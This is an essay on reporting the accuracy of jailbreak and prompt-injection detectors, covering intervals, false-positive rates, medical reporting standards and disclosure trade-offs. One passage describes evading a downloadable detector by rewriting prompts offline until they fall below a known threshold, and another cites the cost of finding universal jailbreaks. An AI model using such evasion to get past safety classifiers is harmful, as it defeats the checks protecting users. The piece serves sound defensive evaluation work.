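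Stating the size of a test set at least lets readers judge the results. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) reports that its smallest attack set has 16 prompts, so readers can see that the 6% blocked by Llama Guard 3 was one prompt, with a confidence interval of 1% to 28%. The model card *prompt guard oss small*, with results from August 2026, lists the number of prompts and the false-positive rate for each of nine benchmarks.

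### Intervals that are too narrow

Goehausen and Sousa compared their detector's F1 with other researchers' results on 380 prompts. To allow for the smaller sample, they repeatedly drew 380 of their own 400 predictions and got an interval of 0.837 to 0.854 around an F1 of 0.845. That is a margin of less than 1 point either side, whereas a score near 85% on 380 independent prompts normally has a margin of about 3.6 points.

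This is probably because they drew without replacement. Each draw then leaves out only 20 of the 400 prompts, so the draws are nearly identical and the expected margin shrinks to about 0.8 points. Lakera Guard, a commercial rival, had an F1 of 0.809, which is far outside the published interval but right at the edge of an ordinary one, before allowing for the rival's own sampling error.

garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a sounder routine. garak is an open-source scanner that probes language models for weaknesses, and its detectors judge whether a response shows the weakness. For each detector with at least 50 labelled responses, it resamples the two classes separately 10,000 times and stores a 95% interval with the score.

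But garak gives an interval only for F1, and uses F1 to sort detectors into tiers. An illustrative entry in the documentation has 90% recall and an F1 of 0.85, with an interval of 0.78 to 0.91. The F1 puts the detector in the top tier, "Excellent", although the interval extends into the tier below. The entry also lists a "pass recall" of 0.75, the share of harmless responses that the detector does not flag, so the false-positive rate is 25%. That is far too high for a detector that blocks traffic.

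### What carries over from medicine

Medical researchers have a reporting standard for a very similar kind of study. STARD, whose 2015 version has 30 items, covers studies that compare a diagnostic test with a reference diagnosis. Many of its items apply to detectors almost word for word. Authors should say:

- whether they recruited patients consecutively, at random or for convenience
- which cut-off they used, and whether they fixed it in advance
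- whether the people making the reference diagnosis knew the test result
- what they did with inconclusive results
- how the test results and diagnoses cross-tabulate, with intervals on the accuracy figures

The cross-tabulation alone would fill many of the gaps above, because a reader can compute the rates and their intervals from its four counts.

The STARD checklist also includes how severe the disease was in patients who had it, and which other conditions the rest had. The equivalent for a detector is to report results by attack family, and separate false-positive rates for harmless inputs that resemble attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) shows why those separate rates matter. Anthropic's earlier classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge exam and 26% in a harder, graduate-level exam. A chemist deciding whether to use the assistant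 would learn little from the false-positive rate averaged over all users.

Detector reports need some items that a medical checklist has less reason to include. Attackers, unlike diseases, can study a test and change their methods to evade it, so a detector report has to include whether the attackers could adapt. It should also include how many independent families the attacks come from and how the team checked for overlap with the training data.

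### The company's report

The company's report could read as follows, with invented details for the steps that earlier sections left open.

> The 200 attacks are single English prompts, 20 for each of ten published jailbreak methods. The training data contain none of these methods or requests, and no near-duplicates. Before testing, the company fixed the threshold at the sixth-highest score among 500 harmless prompts from the assistant's own traffic. On 1,000 further harmless prompts, the detector raised 8 false alarms (0.8%, 95% interval 0.4% to 1.6%), which does not confirm that the false-alarm rate is within the 1% budget. It caught 180 of the 200 attacks (90%, interval 71% to 97%, allowing for differences between methods). On the worst method it caught 9 of 20 (45%, interval 20% to 73%, corrected for looking at ten methods). Two reviewers relabelled 50 random attacks without seeing the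 detector's output and judged 2 harmless. The company did not test other languages, longer conversations, uploaded documents, repeated attempts, or attackers who adapt to the detector.

The same result can be shortened to "90% recall at under 1% FPR", and both numbers are correct. The table shows how each item added to this version changes the reader's understanding.

| Item | What it changes |
|---|---|
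| Attack population | The 90% applies to one kind of English prompt, and not to everything attackers might send |
| Split rule | The detector caught new attacks, and didn't just recognise ones from its training data |
| Calibration data | A buyer with different traffic knows to set a new threshold |
| Locked threshold | The company didn't pick the threshold that made the test result look best |
| Interval on the FPR | The true rate could be 1.6%, so "under 1%" describes the sample only |
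| Interval on recall | Recall on similar methods could plausibly be as low as 71% |
| Worst method | An attacker who finds this method gets through more than half the time |
| Label check | If 4% of the attacks are harmless, recall on the real ones is between 89.6% and 93.8% |
| Untested conditions | The buyer knows which tests to run before relying on the detector |

The last percentages are the lowest and highest possible recall if 8 of the 200 attacks are harmless. The detector caught 172 of the 192 real attacks if it flagged all 8 harmless ones, and 180 if it flagged none of them. The reviewers read only 50 prompts, so the share of harmless ones could also be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

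A buyer who requires at least 85% recall and at most 1% false alarms would accept the detector based on the short claim, but the full report doesn't establish that it meets either requirement. The buyer might still choose it, but would probably ask for tests with more attack methods and a stricter threshold first.

### Signs of an unreliable figure

Each sign in the table is a reason to write to the authors before relying on their number.

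| Sign | Question for the authors |
|---|---|
| Recall, F1 or AUROC appears without a false-positive rate | How many harmless inputs did you test, and how many did the detector flag at the same threshold? |
| The false-positive rate is exactly 1% | Which data did you use to set the threshold, and what rate did you then measure on other data? |
| A percentage has no counts, especially 0% or 100% | How many out of how many? |
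| The interval is narrower than 2√(p(1 − p)/n) either side | What did you resample, and did you draw with replacement? |
| One recall figure covers all attacks | How many families are there, and what is recall on the worst one? |
| The attacks were public before the detector was trained | How did you look for the same prompts, templates and sources in the training data? |
| A new version beats the old one by a wide margin | Did you select the test attacks because the old version missed them? |
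| The false-positive rate is far below what outsiders measure | Did you tune the detector for that traffic, and do customers get the same settings? |

In the formula, p is the reported rate and n is the number of inputs. A narrower interval can be legitimate, for example when the authors make no claims about families they didn't test, but they should say so.

The last sign applies to Lakera's advertised false-positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2%. According to Goehausen and Sousa, this rate comes from an internal benchmark, with the detector calibrated for each customer. They cite outside tests that found rates of 12.4% on harmless prompts with suspicious words and 17.4% on another set of harmless prompts. Goehausen and Sousa sell a competing detector, and those prompts are harder than ordinary traffic, so the outside figures don't refute the advertised one. But a customer who uses the detector without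 calibration has no reason to expect a rate of 0.1%.

The question about settings also applies to their own product. They say the version they deploy had extra training on internal data, so its results may differ from the published ones.

### Whether full reporting costs too much

Once the test is done, most of this reporting takes little time away from work on the detector. The company already has the counts, and software computes the intervals in seconds. At two minutes per prompt, relabelling 50 attacks takes each reviewer less than two hours. Listing what nobody tested takes almost no time. Goehausen and Sousa, for example, list image attacks, voice, very long documents, attackers who adapt to their detector and several other gaps.

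A small team may not be able to afford 40 new attack families or 15,000 harmless prompts, but it can still report the wide interval that its ten families support. The team has to state the uncertainty, which it can do with any amount of data.

A developer who reports recall as "71% to 97%" looks worse to buyers than a rival who reports "90%", even if the two detectors are equally good. No single developer can fix this, but buyers can by asking every vendor for the same counts. Outside testers can help by running many detectors on the same tests and publishing the results in one format.

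### Whether publishing helps attackers

A published threshold can help an attacker who can run the detector. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2, so an attacker who knows that a company uses it to block prompts scoring above 0.8 can rewrite a prompt offline until it scores 0.79, then send it once. If the detector runs only on the company's servers and the company never reveals its scores, the threshold is of little use to an attacker. Readers need only the rule to interpret the results, so in both cases the company can publish the rule, such as "sixth-highest of 500 calibration scores", and keep the value private.

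Naming the worst family is riskier, because it tells attackers where to start. The report above gives the recall on the worst method without naming it. An attacker learns only that some published method works fairly often, which most attackers would assume anyway.

Timm and colleagues produced two versions of their report. The public one omits operational details of the jailbreaks that worked. They sent the full version to the AI companies before publication, and offer it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. A detector vendor could likewise give a full version of its report to its customers, who need to know which attacks to defend against by other means.

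Secrecy protects more when a weakness is harder to find. Timm and colleagues estimate that a random search with their tools finds a jailbreak that works across a whole area of misuse for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those prices, hiding the name of a weak family barely delays a determined attacker, and customers who don't know about the weakness stay exposed. If a system suspends accounts after a few flagged prompts, each guess is more expensive for the attacker, which strengthens the case for keeping the name private until the developer has fixed the problem.

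In the paper introducing their new classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues described two ways to get past the previous generation, with examples. For one of the new versions, they disclosed only that outside experts had found universal jailbreaks using substantial effort and automated tools.

Developers also have a good reason to keep their test prompts private, because anyone could train on public ones. Chennabasappa and colleagues chose their private benchmark to be unlike Prompt Guard's training data, so they left out competitors' results. That is fair, since the benchmark may resemble another detector's training data. But neither reason applies to the number of prompts, the number of families or the confidence intervals, which Meta could publish without revealing any prompts.
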